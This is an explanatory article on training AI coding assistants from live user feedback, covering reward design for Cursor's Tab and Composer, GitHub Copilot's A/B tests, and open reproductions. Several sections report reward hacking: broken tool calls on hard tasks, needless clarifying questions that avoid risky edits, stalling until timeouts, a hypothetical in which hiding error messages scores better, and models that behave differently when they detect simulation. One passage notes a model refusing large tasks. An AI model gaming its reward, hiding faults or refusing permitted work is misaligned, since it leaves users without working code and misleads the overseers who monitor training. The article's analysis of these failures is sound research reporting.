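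Developers disagree about how many suggestions they want, and acceptance records reflect this. A grader that applies the same fixed pass mark for staying silent to everyone averages out these differences. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes a setting that now lets each Copilot user choose.

Running the code would avoid some of the biases of both users and graders, and GitHub plans to refine its rewards for code that builds and passes its tests. But it has found that test results don't always match what developers prefer. The code also often can't be run, because the programmer is halfway through a line. Microsoft's grader requires code to compile after an edit only if it compiled before.

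## Reinforcement learning on live users

Microsoft's grader estimates how good a suggestion is, whereas Cursor trains on what users do with it and releases an updated model every few hours. Cursor first did this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and then with its agent, Composer.

### Tab's reward

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess the next edit from the code on the screen, so Tab should suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wanted Tab to learn when to do this instead of relying on a separate filter, because the model already had a detailed internal representation of the code.

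They explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it yields an average reward of 0.15. At 10%, the average reward is -0.15. The model therefore maximises its reward by showing suggestions only when their chance of acceptance is above 25%.

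The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection:

(1 − t) × p − t × (1 − p) = p − t

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two rewards. With a reward of a for an acceptance and −b for a rejection, the threshold is b ÷ (a + b), so multiplying both rewards by ten leaves it unchanged. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many unwanted suggestions a wanted one is worth. At 25%, one acceptance offsets three rejections.

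The model does not receive the value of p. Cursor's engineers presume that it learns an internal estimate of p, or at least whether p is above the threshold.

This simple reward would favour short suggestions, as the acceptance rate does. In the earlier example, where users accept 90% of one-line suggestions and 48% of seven-line ones, the average reward is 0.65 for the short ones and 0.23 for the long ones. Multiplying the reward by the number of lines reverses the order, with 0.65 for the short ones and about 1.6 for the long ones. Cursor's real reward accounts for size and for Tab's ability to jump elsewhere in the code and make further suggestions. The company hasn't published the full formula.

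### From a keypress to new weights

To turn these rewards into better weights, Cursor relies on the policy gradient theorem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in this case the Tab model. If J(θ) is the average reward of a model with weights θ, then

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation (the state of the user's code), and a is the model's action, which is either a particular suggestion or silence. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R(s, a) is the reward. ∇ log π is again the change in the weights that makes the action more likely, and E is an average over the situations users are in and the actions the current model takes. The formula is the same as the one Microsoft used for Copilot, except that it has no baseline and uses one attempt per situation instead of eight.

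The theorem is useful because Cursor can't know how a user would have reacted to every possible suggestion. For a single situation, the proof starts with the average reward, which is the sum of π(a) × R(a) over all actions. How a user reacts to a given suggestion doesn't depend on the weights, so changing them affects only π, and the gradient is the sum of ∇π(a) × R(a). Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, the gradient is also the average of R(a) × ∇ log π(a) over the model's own actions, which Cursor can estimate from a log of those actions and users' responses.

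As a very small example, imagine a model with one weight, z, that determines the probability q of showing a certain suggestion, with q = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient is then

q × (1 − q) × (p − 0.25)

If the model shows the suggestion 60% of the time and users accept it 10% of the time, the gradient is 0.24 × −0.15, or −0.036, so training lowers z. Showing no suggestion has a reward of zero, so training doesn't reinforce it directly. It becomes more common because the model shows unpopular suggestions less often.

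The formula also implies that training is slow to bring back a suggestion the model has nearly stopped making. Suppose q has fallen to 1% and users' needs then change, so that they would accept the suggestion 60% of the time. The gradient is only 0.0035, compared with 0.084 if q were still 60%, so training would at first correct the mistake about 24 times more slowly. The model rarely makes the suggestion and so gets little feedback on it, just as a filter gets none on suggestions it hides. Live training therefore needs a model that still makes some choices at random.

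### Twelve or more releases a day

The average in the theorem is over the current model's actions, but after one update, the company's records come from the previous model. Suppose that in some situation the old model wrote completion A 80% of the time and completion B 20% of the time, and the new model does the reverse. The old records then contain four examples of A for each example of B.

The company could correct this by giving each A a weight of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8) and each B a weight of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). But 100 records weighted this way have an effective sample size of only 31. Weighting also can't show how users would react to a completion the old model never wrote. A single update usually changes a model far less than this, but the differences add up over many updates.

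Cursor releases each new version of Tab, its code-completion model, to users before taking the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allowed 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab received 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle, although many produced no suggestion and some came from people who didn't allow training on their data.

The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Together these figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Cursor didn't publish the acceptance rates themselves. If the old rate was 30%, the change per 1,000 old suggestions would be:

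| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |

Users would see 30% fewer unwanted suggestions and lose none of the wanted ones. The milder filter that Mozannar and colleagues tested on Microsoft's records did worse, hiding 25% of suggestions, including about 6% of those users had accepted. The products differ, though, and Cursor gave no margin of error.

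The gain may not have required live training. GitHub achieved much the same with its May 2025 next-edit release, without updating the model every two hours. Cursor also didn't report how long the suggestions were or how much of the accepted code users kept. The results are good evidence that Tab learnt when not to make a suggestion, but little evidence about whether it wrote better code.

### Why Composer learns from real users

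Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model works on coding tasks in virtual machines that reproduce the product's tools, and training rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. These simulations can be very realistic, but they don't include a user. Researchers can train another model to simulate the user, but Composer then learns from any mistakes in that model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues use real users to remove this source of error.

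Another weakness of simulation is that a model can sometimes tell its environment is fake and then behave differently than it does in production, according to Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model can't learn to do this while it trains on live users, because its environment is real.

Live training can't replace simulation, however. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback to learn from. Composer first has to learn tool use and reasoning in simulation, where failed attempts waste some computing time but not customers' time.

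### The five-hour cycle

Each cycle starts with the current version of Composer working for real users. Software in the editor records their responses, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns them into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the checkpoint doesn't perform significantly worse than the previous one, Cursor releases it behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

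A live update needs so much data partly because each request gets only one attempt. When a user is unhappy, a single attempt doesn't show whether Composer did badly or the task was too hard. In simulation, the training program can compare several attempts at the same task.

Suppose Composer succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. If success earns 1 and failure 0, rewards have a variance of 0.25 around the overall average of 0.5, but only 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) around each task's own average. Without repeated attempts to estimate each task's average, the program needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples for an equally precise update. Users add more noise because they may complain about good work or quietly accept bad work.

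Microsoft could therefore train its Copilot model with much smaller batches. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports batches of 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts.

Cassano also called live training "pretty inefficient" because the graphics processors are idle for long periods while they wait for users. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs Composer during training, said in the same conversation that a simulated training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. Cursor could take 20 to 60 such steps in the time it needs for one live update.

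In simulation, Cursor keeps its processors busy by starting new attempts while the training program is still learning from earlier ones, which makes the data slightly stale. The model's weights may change halfway through an attempt. Dzhulgakov thinks the loss from this is a few per cent and that the extra computing more than makes up for it.

Cursor is stricter with live data because stale records can push a behaviour too far. Suppose users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and one update shortens them to about the right length. If the program trains on the same complaints again, it will shorten the explanations further. The old records contain no reactions to the new length, so they can't correct this. Fresh records would include users asking for more detail.

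### What the A/B test measured

In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 behind Auto, user behaviour changed only slightly. Persisting edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. If 100 of every 1,000 responses had led to a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 97 would do so afterwards. Users' waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the actual rates, the number of users or the margins of error.

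*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) explains that in such tests a language model reads users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Composer's live reward also comes partly from users' responses, and partly from the edits the model makes. Cursor keeps the details secret, but the reward and the test probably measure much the same things. The A/B test therefore shows that training improved roughly what it aimed to improve, which is an achievement with such noisy data, but it isn't independent evidence that the code was more correct. The shorter wait may also have made some users less likely to complain.

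Live training has so far been a finishing step; Dzhulgakov called it the "cherry on top". Cursor built Composer 2 mainly through further training on code and simulated RL, and the model scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

### Broken tool calls

Reward hacking appeared in Composer's live training too. Composer has to write a tool call in a particular format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learnt to avoid the negative reward by writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

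A model can learn to make broken calls without intending to cheat. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6. Discarding an example with a broken call has the same effect on the weights as giving it a reward of zero, so a broken call scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. On a task with an 80% chance, an honest attempt averages 0.6, so a broken call scores worse. Training makes honest failures less likely but doesn't penalise broken calls, so broken calls become relatively more common on hard tasks.

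Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples with a reward of −1, so the model could never score higher by making a broken call than by attempting the task.

The same kind of hack can appear without live users. In the AI Engineer talk *Learning on the job* (2026), Raymond Feng describes a simulated training run that discarded any attempt that exceeded a time limit. On difficult problems, the model learnt to make many slow tool calls in quick succession until its time ran out. In another run, about 10% of tool calls failed because of network problems, and the model's responses became steadily shorter although nothing in the reward penalised length. At that rate, if a single failure ruins an attempt, an attempt with three calls avoids one 73% of the time and an attempt with ten calls only 35%.

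### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer could avoid a lower reward for a bad edit by not making it. It learnt to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, Composer could always improve its reward by asking instead of making a risky edit, however rarely it already edited. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but hasn't published the new formula.

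One possible fix is to penalise questions. If the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, the model should edit only when its chance of success is above 50%. If the reward for a question is −0.4 instead, the threshold falls to 30%, because an edit with a 30% chance of success also has an average reward of −0.4. If the penalty is too large, the model will guess what an unclear request means.

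A reward of zero for doing nothing worked well for Tab because users hadn't asked for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for work, so a needless question wastes their time. Companies that move this kind of reward from a code completer to an agent can't assume that behaviour scored at zero is still harmless.

This hack could also make an A/B test look better. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If the agent asks questions instead of making the 20 riskiest edits, and users would have kept 10 of those, they now keep 70 out of 80. The share kept rises from 80% to 87.5%, even though users keep 10 fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report the editing rate for their A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether this affected the 2.28% gain.

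Simulated training had also produced odd habits. According to AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer* (2025), early versions of the first Composer made too many edits, but with more training the model learnt to search and read files first. During training, Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and using the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits and built a separate test for whether the model edits code when a user has only asked a question.

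### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data can become a way to earn reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

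The last claim is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is difficult to achieve. The two hacks appeared because the reward didn't do this. Users may well have found the needless questions annoying, but the reward at the time didn't penalise the model for asking them. By Cursor's own account, monitoring caught the decline in edits.

Real users make some reward hacks easier to find, but monitoring can also catch hacks in simulation. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, which made it more prone to reward hacking. Cursor used monitoring tools to find and diagnose the problems.

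Cursor's argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly. If Composer claims to have added a button and there is no button, the user will say so, and a reward based on her reply will discourage this. The argument fails when she doesn't notice the fault, as in this invented example of two ways to handle a difficult request:

| | Works | Fails visibly | Fails unnoticed | Average reward |
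|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fix the cause | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Hide the error message | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.9 |

The reward is 1 if the user seems satisfied and −1 if she complains. Hiding the error works less often but earns more than twice as much reward, so live training would favour it. Adding more users wouldn't help, because they would all reward the same unnoticed failures. A fault that someone finds a month later would also be rewarded, since Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour. The section "When users accept work that is wrong" covers how often users miss faults in practice.

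Simulated training can run tests on code that a user would only skim, but it can't measure whether the user wanted the change. Cursor uses both simulated and live training, and tests each live checkpoint before release. These tests should prevent some of the harm from unnoticed faults, provided that they cover the kind of fault the model has learnt to hide.

### The RLinf reproduction

About a month after Cursor described Tab's training, the developers of RLinf, an open-source system for reinforcement learning, built their own version. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) explains how they connected it to Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They changed Continue to report an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and a rejection if she makes another edit first or doesn't press it within 10 seconds.

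This rule counts ignored suggestions as rejections, so a user who answers the phone has the same effect on training as one who dislikes the suggestion. It could also penalise long suggestions, which take more time to check.

The developers couldn't use the usual method of comparing several attempts at one task, since each live request produces one completion and one response. They chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far training moves the model. For each completion, PPO calculates r, its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training then maximises

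min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

PPO usually computes the advantage, A, using a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. RLinf left out the critic and based A directly on the reward. The clip function keeps r within a narrow range. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, an accepted completion stops affecting the weights once it has become 20% more likely, which limits how much one accidental keypress can change the model.

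RLinf then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on about 3,000 Python examples and tested it on 1,000 more. The model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than the 6.5 scored by the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family.

These scores came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because the developers didn't have enough real users. The same model took the place of users during training, so the small model may partly have learnt to produce output that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly. The experiment shows that the software works and that the training method can raise a reward, but it doesn't reproduce Cursor's result with real people.

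### Tencent's alternative

Tencent also learns from what its users do, but doesn't use RL for code completion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes how the company trains the completion model in its CodeBuddy assistant on the code that users eventually write.

When CodeBuddy requests a completion, it records the code before and after the cursor. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the correct completion. A language model shortens this text to the part the user needed at the time, and another check removes syntax errors, passwords and examples where it is unclear whether the model should have written anything. The rest becomes data for supervised fine-tuning.

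Like the corrections that Misra and colleagues studied, these records include what the user wrote in place of a rejected suggestion. Tab's reward doesn't use that information. The method also doesn't need fresh data from the current model, because the training target is the user's code rather than the model's output. Tencent used 50,000 examples for its main training, although its 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud generate about 2.7 million requests a day.

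Over five months, the acceptance rate among these internal users rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These relative gains are larger than Tab's 28%, so a company can improve acceptance substantially without live RL. But the starting models differed, and the internal figures compare different months instead of random groups of users.

Acceptance grew by 39% in relative terms, but the share of code written by the model grew by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3% internally. Shorter suggestions may explain part of the difference, because Tencent trained the model on pieces of code that a user can check in seconds.

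Tencent also had to train its model when not to suggest code. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten with code worked best. More empty answers made the model withhold suggestions too often, and Dong and colleagues recommend a smaller share for larger datasets. Tencent controls how often the model makes suggestions through the balance of examples, while Cursor does so through the rewards for acceptance and rejection.

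The user's final code can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues call it verified because professionals are responsible for their work, but acknowledge that it may be a quick workaround.

### When a task lasts for hours

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but more informative, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. For example, a user who finds that a new payment page works has better evidence than one who has only glanced at part of its code.

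Longer tasks also fit poorly into a five-hour cycle. If tasks start at a steady rate and the company trains only on those that finish before the cycle ends, it would include 90% of half-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and no eight-hour ones. The model would learn mostly from short tasks. Waiting for every task to finish would avoid this but delay updates. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening its cycle to make training more stable, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

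Another difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the result. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and the user is unhappy, a single negative reward discourages all 300, including the ones that were right. Conversely, Cursor found that one failed call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so the model learns little from the mistake.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise signal to its RL. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint. The hint might lower the probability of calling the wrong tool from 60% to 5%. Training then moves the model's probability without the hint towards 5%, for that step only.

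This technique, called self-distillation, suits live training because it needs only one attempt per task, and a user's correction can supply the hint. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents an open framework that learns from users' corrections and repeated requests while they use an agent. From this feedback, it extracts a judgment of how well the agent did and directions for improvement. A reward based only on user satisfaction would lose the directions.

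Hints can teach the wrong lesson, though. Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory trains models on production data, gives an example in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). If a user can't log in and the hint is that her login token has expired, the model may learn to give that diagnosis without investigating. Trajectory has a language model rewrite the hint as advice to check the logs. Malde also found that training became unstable in models of around 120 billion parameters on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The models increasingly wrote words such as "wait" and "but", and kept reconsidering instead of making progress.

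Trajectory's early customers include Harvey, Decagon and Rogo, which make AI products for law, customer service and finance. Trajectory still trains models in offline batches, and Malde said a system that learns immediately from live use is far away.

Cursor also uses its records in a way that doesn't require fast releases. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says that the company and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. The model learned from these interactions how agents work inside a codebase, and then went through RL on difficult problems.

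## Testing the model together with the product around it

Users react to a model's output only after the harness has shaped it, so their feedback reflects the model and the harness together. Kasper (2026) writes in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* that developers using agents in Microsoft's editor interact with the harness, of which the model is only one part.

### One model, different editors

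Microsoft's engineers measured the editor's contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the editor for randomly chosen users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes three such experiments. The largest effect came from a small change to the editor, which had sometimes repeated a grey-text suggestion as a proposed edit after the user ignored it and moved her cursor. Preventing this cut dismissals per user by 22.40%, with no significant change in acceptances or in accepted and retained characters (ARC).

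The editor also shows the start of a long suggestion as soon as it arrives and reveals the rest gradually. Turning this off cut accepted suggestions per user by 10.22%. Most of that drop came from users seeing 6.51% fewer suggestions, since acceptances per suggestion shown fell by only about 4% (0.898 ÷ 0.935 = 0.96).

Another change involved the format in which the editor predicts the start of the model's answer. The model can check this prediction faster than it can generate the same text one token at a time. With an older format, suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear and users accepted 7.87% fewer of them.

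Some changes made no detectable difference to users' behaviour. The editor normally waits 200 milliseconds before showing a stored suggestion. Removing the wait made suggestions appear 8.90% sooner on average but didn't significantly improve any measure of quality or engagement, so the engineers kept the wait.

Two separate experiments compared the new Copilot model with the older pair of models, the first in the unchanged editor and the second with four editor changes. An asterisk marks a result indistinguishable from chance.

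| Change per user | New model alone | New model with editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.73% | +4.78%* |
| Suggestions accepted | +2.92%* | +4.43%* |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.24% | −10.06% |
| Suggestions ignored | +9.31% | +5.64%* |
| ARC at 30 seconds | −13.27% | −3.25%* |
| ARC at 5 minutes | −11.56% | −2.42%* |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.82% | −11.00% |

The model's weights were the same in both columns. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that the new model annoyed people and that they kept less of its code.

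The fall in dismissals seems to come entirely from not showing ignored suggestions again. The users in the right-hand column were the group that had this change in the earlier experiment, where they dismissed 22.40% fewer suggestions than users who had only the other three changes. Those other users must therefore have dismissed about 16% more than users of the older models (0.8994 ÷ 0.776 = 1.16).

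The recovery in ARC is harder to explain. ARC relative to the older models rose by about 12% between the two columns (0.9675 ÷ 0.8673). The four editor changes were also measured separately, and their combined effect would raise 30-second ARC by only about 6%. None of the four effects was significant. The experiments involved different users at different times, so part of the recovery may be chance.

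### When the interface gets into the training data

If a company trains on such records, it may reward or penalise the model for something the editor did. For example, if the editor shows an ignored suggestion again and the user dismisses it, the log contains two failures for one suggestion, and neither shows that the code was wrong.

Even a small effect on how often users accept suggestions can reverse what the model learns. In the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab model, showing a suggestion has a positive average reward if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose they accept a certain kind of suggestion 26% of the time with gradual display and 24% without it. The average reward is +0.01 with gradual display and −0.01 without it, so training would make these suggestions more common in the first case and rarer in the second. If the company later improves the display, the model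 will be slow to bring them back.

The interface can also make the model look more successful than it is. During an internal test of the new Copilot model, Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users, and 25 replied. Sixteen wrote about problems or improvements, and six of those described trouble with the editor, such as suggestions taking over the Tab or Enter key. A programmer who presses Tab to indent a line may accept a suggestion she hasn't read, which the log records as a success.

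A company can reduce these errors by storing the editor's version with each record and comparing only suggestions made in the same version. It can also replay recorded sessions through a simulated editor, as Microsoft does, to rebuild the model's input after the prompt format changes, but this cannot recreate the users' reactions.

Sometimes a model makes mistakes because it lacks a tool. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Applied Compute developed it with Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin and the Windsurf editor. Staff complained that one version kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out if it had a tool for looking up a variable's definition.

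The developers found that the model had no efficient way to look up definitions, so they added lookup tools to both the editor and the training environment, then retrained the model. After an earlier version flagged too many harmless changes, they had adjusted the reward to penalise false reports more heavily. Increasing that penalty again without adding the tools might have taught the model to stop reporting real bugs too.

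### Training inside a copy of the product

Agents depend on the harness even more than code completers do, because they work through its tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for other companies' models in Cursor's harness next to the scores their developers published. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing reported problems in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, while its developer reported 73.0%. That gap is as large as the improvement from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, though some of it may come from other differences in the test settings.

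Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, so these figures also affect how much improvement can be attributed to Cursor's training. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, 8.6 points above Kimi's score in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 above Kimi's published score. Much of the gain on this test may have come from learning to use Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, 10.9 points above Kimi's published score, so the training did more than adapt the model to the harness.

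Teo, Jha and colleagues report in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that the coding agent Cognition trained in its own Cascade harness performed worse in other harnesses, partly because more of its tool calls failed. They don't consider the other harnesses worse, since models tuned for those might do just as well there.

Companies test the model and the product together partly because models are trained to use particular tools. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. According to Heule and Katz, either kind of model can use either format, but the unfamiliar one takes more reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each outside model the format it was trained on.

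With Composer, Cursor can instead fit the model to the harness. During training, it runs a separate copy of its product's servers so that tools such as searching code by meaning work as they do for customers. It deliberately makes a few things different, such as checking the model's tool calls more strictly. Slightly careless calls that the product would accept fail in training, which teaches the model to be more precise. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Cassano said he thought Composer would know what to do in Cursor even without the instructions in its prompt.

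Cursor also trains Composer to summarise its own conversation, a job the harness usually does. Long tasks need these summaries because the conversation eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. Composer writes them during RL, and the final reward for the task applies to them too, so training favours summaries that help the model finish. This led to fewer errors than summarising with a separate prompt and used far fewer tokens. Heule and Katz say Cursor also tried using a more expensive model for the summaries, but dropped the idea after seeing almost no improvement in an A/B test.

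A model fitted this closely to its harness can become outdated when the harness changes. Teo and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which staff used the model, engineers fixed the problems they found in the tools and prompts, and the company retrained the model on the updated harness. The model's higher speed, up to 950 tokens a second, also exposed delays elsewhere, so Cognition had to rewrite the parts of Windsurf that check code and run commands. This saved up to two seconds per step.

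For SWE-Check, Feng and colleagues measured how long staff waited before leaving an early version, then designed the reward to penalise slow answers according to the share of people who would have left by then. If 40% had left after 20 seconds, for example, a 20-second answer would receive a penalty of 0.4. The developers applied this penalty only in a short final phase of training, because models trained on speed and accuracy together from the start tended to become very fast but miss real bugs. The measure may combine the effects of the model and the product, since some people probably left because the reports were poor.

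### Finding out which part failed

A company that changes the model and the harness together has to work out which one caused a problem. A broken search tool, for example, could look like a decline in the model's abilities. Cursor sorts failed tool calls by cause. Invalid arguments count as a model mistake, an outage at an outside search service as the provider's fault, and any error without a known cause as a bug in the harness. Because models fail at different rates, Cursor calculates a normal error rate for each combination of tool and model, and alerts engineers when errors rise well above it.

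Cursor also A/B tests different harnesses, sometimes removing a part to see the effect. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cursor removed the tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most in situations such as answering questions about large codebases.

Even a fault that clearly comes from the model may be easier to fix in the harness. Heule and Katz describe a model that started refusing work as its context filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. Cursor reduced these refusals by changing the prompt, without retraining the model.

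Comparisons between companies need similar care. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition tested its own models with the same harness and settings as in Windsurf, and ran Composer 1.5 in Cursor's command-line tool. It tried two openly available models in two harnesses each and reported the better result for each model. This is a reasonable way to compare what customers would get, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

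### From checkpoint to release

Microsoft built its unified Copilot model in two phases, first combining the two models that suggest edits and then adding code completion. The first phase took 188 training runs and the second took 35, and each run could produce many checkpoints. The engineers therefore began by screening checkpoints with a test of just 19 cases based on earlier failures. If a checkpoint did well, they also tested its neighbours, sometimes every ten training steps, because scores rose and fell noticeably within a run.

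The best checkpoints went through four larger offline tests, followed by staff use and the A/B test. GitHub used the same three kinds of test for its next-edit model. For its completion model, it also asked experts in particular programming languages to judge the suggestions.

In the A/B test, a candidate had to achieve its purpose, such as faster suggestions, without a significant decline in any guardrail, a measure that a company doesn't necessarily want to improve but won't allow to get worse. Microsoft's guardrails were accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, ARC, and whether users accepted suggestions on at least two days. GitHub had a stricter requirement for its completion model, which it would release only if an A/B test showed statistically significant improvements. Microsoft's engineers were mainly trying to replace several models with one, so equal quality was enough.

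A harmful model can pass this lower bar if the experiment is too small or noisy to detect the harm. In the final test of the first phase, dismissals rose by 16.00%, with a margin of error of ±19.10 percentage points, so the true change could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% fewer dismissals to 35% more. Because the result wasn't significant, it didn't block the release. Microsoft's engineers recognise that such a result doesn't prove two models equal, and say they also consider the width of the margin. Halving the margin would take about four times as many users.

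Most candidate models fail. GitHub rejected nearly thirty next-edit models in the summer of 2025, and Microsoft's unified project A/B tested 24 candidates to get two releases. The engineers stopped four of these tests early, mostly because the results were clearly bad.

The remaining failures differed between the phases. In the first, staff noticed faults such as misplaced code in most of the rejected candidates, including the two that passed both the offline tests and the A/B test. In the second, most of the rejected candidates had significantly fewer acceptances or significantly lower ARC. Neither staff use nor the A/B test alone would have caught all of these failures.

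A few colleagues can notice a fault that doesn't show up in the acceptance rate across thousands of users. Suppose 2% of suggestions are in the wrong place and users reject all of them. An acceptance rate of 30% then falls to 29.4%, a relative drop of 2%, which is easy to miss when the margin of error is around 7%. But a colleague who sees two or three misplaced lines in an afternoon will report them.

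The 19-case test grew out of this experience. The final model failed one of the cases by duplicating code, as did every other checkpoint the engineers tested in the second phase, but they judged the effect small enough to accept.

### Do offline scores predict live results?

Twenty of the A/B tests ran to completion, ten in each phase, so Microsoft's engineers could check whether candidates with better offline scores also did better with users. The table gives some of the rank correlations between offline scores and A/B test results. A value of 1 means both measures put the candidates in the same order, −1 means opposite orders, and 0 means no relationship.

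| Offline score | Live measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions scored against human-marked examples | Dismissals | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Suggestions scored against human-marked examples | Acceptances | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Multi-line code that passes unit tests | ARC at 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Estimated acceptances ÷ estimated rejections | Dismissals | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Estimated acceptances ÷ estimated rejections | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
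| The 19 cases | ARC at 30 seconds | – | 0.13 |

None of the associations the engineers reported remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In the strongest one, candidates with higher scores on the human-marked examples received more dismissals, not fewer. A likely explanation is that a model that makes more suggestions finds more of the good edits in the test but also interrupts real users more often.

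The most promising test used a language model to estimate how users would react. Candidates with a better ratio of estimated acceptances to rejections tended to get fewer dismissals in both phases. Neither this ratio nor unit tests, which come closest of these measures to checking correctness, reliably predicted how much code users kept.

These results are a good reason not to choose between two strong candidates by offline score alone, but they show little about how well offline tests catch weak ones. The candidates had already passed offline screening, and the comparison leaves out the four that Microsoft stopped early. If a test removes all the bad models, the rest will have similar scores, and chance will account for much of their order. Also, with only ten candidates, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, even before any correction.

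Jain is more positive about Cursor's own offline test, CursorBench. He reports that its model rankings match those from Cursor's live measures more closely than public benchmark rankings do. This is compatible with Microsoft's account because Jain compares models from different companies, which can differ greatly in ability, while Microsoft compared closely related models. Cursor still relies on live tests to catch output that a grader approves but developers find worse to work with.

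### Twelve measures and 24 candidates

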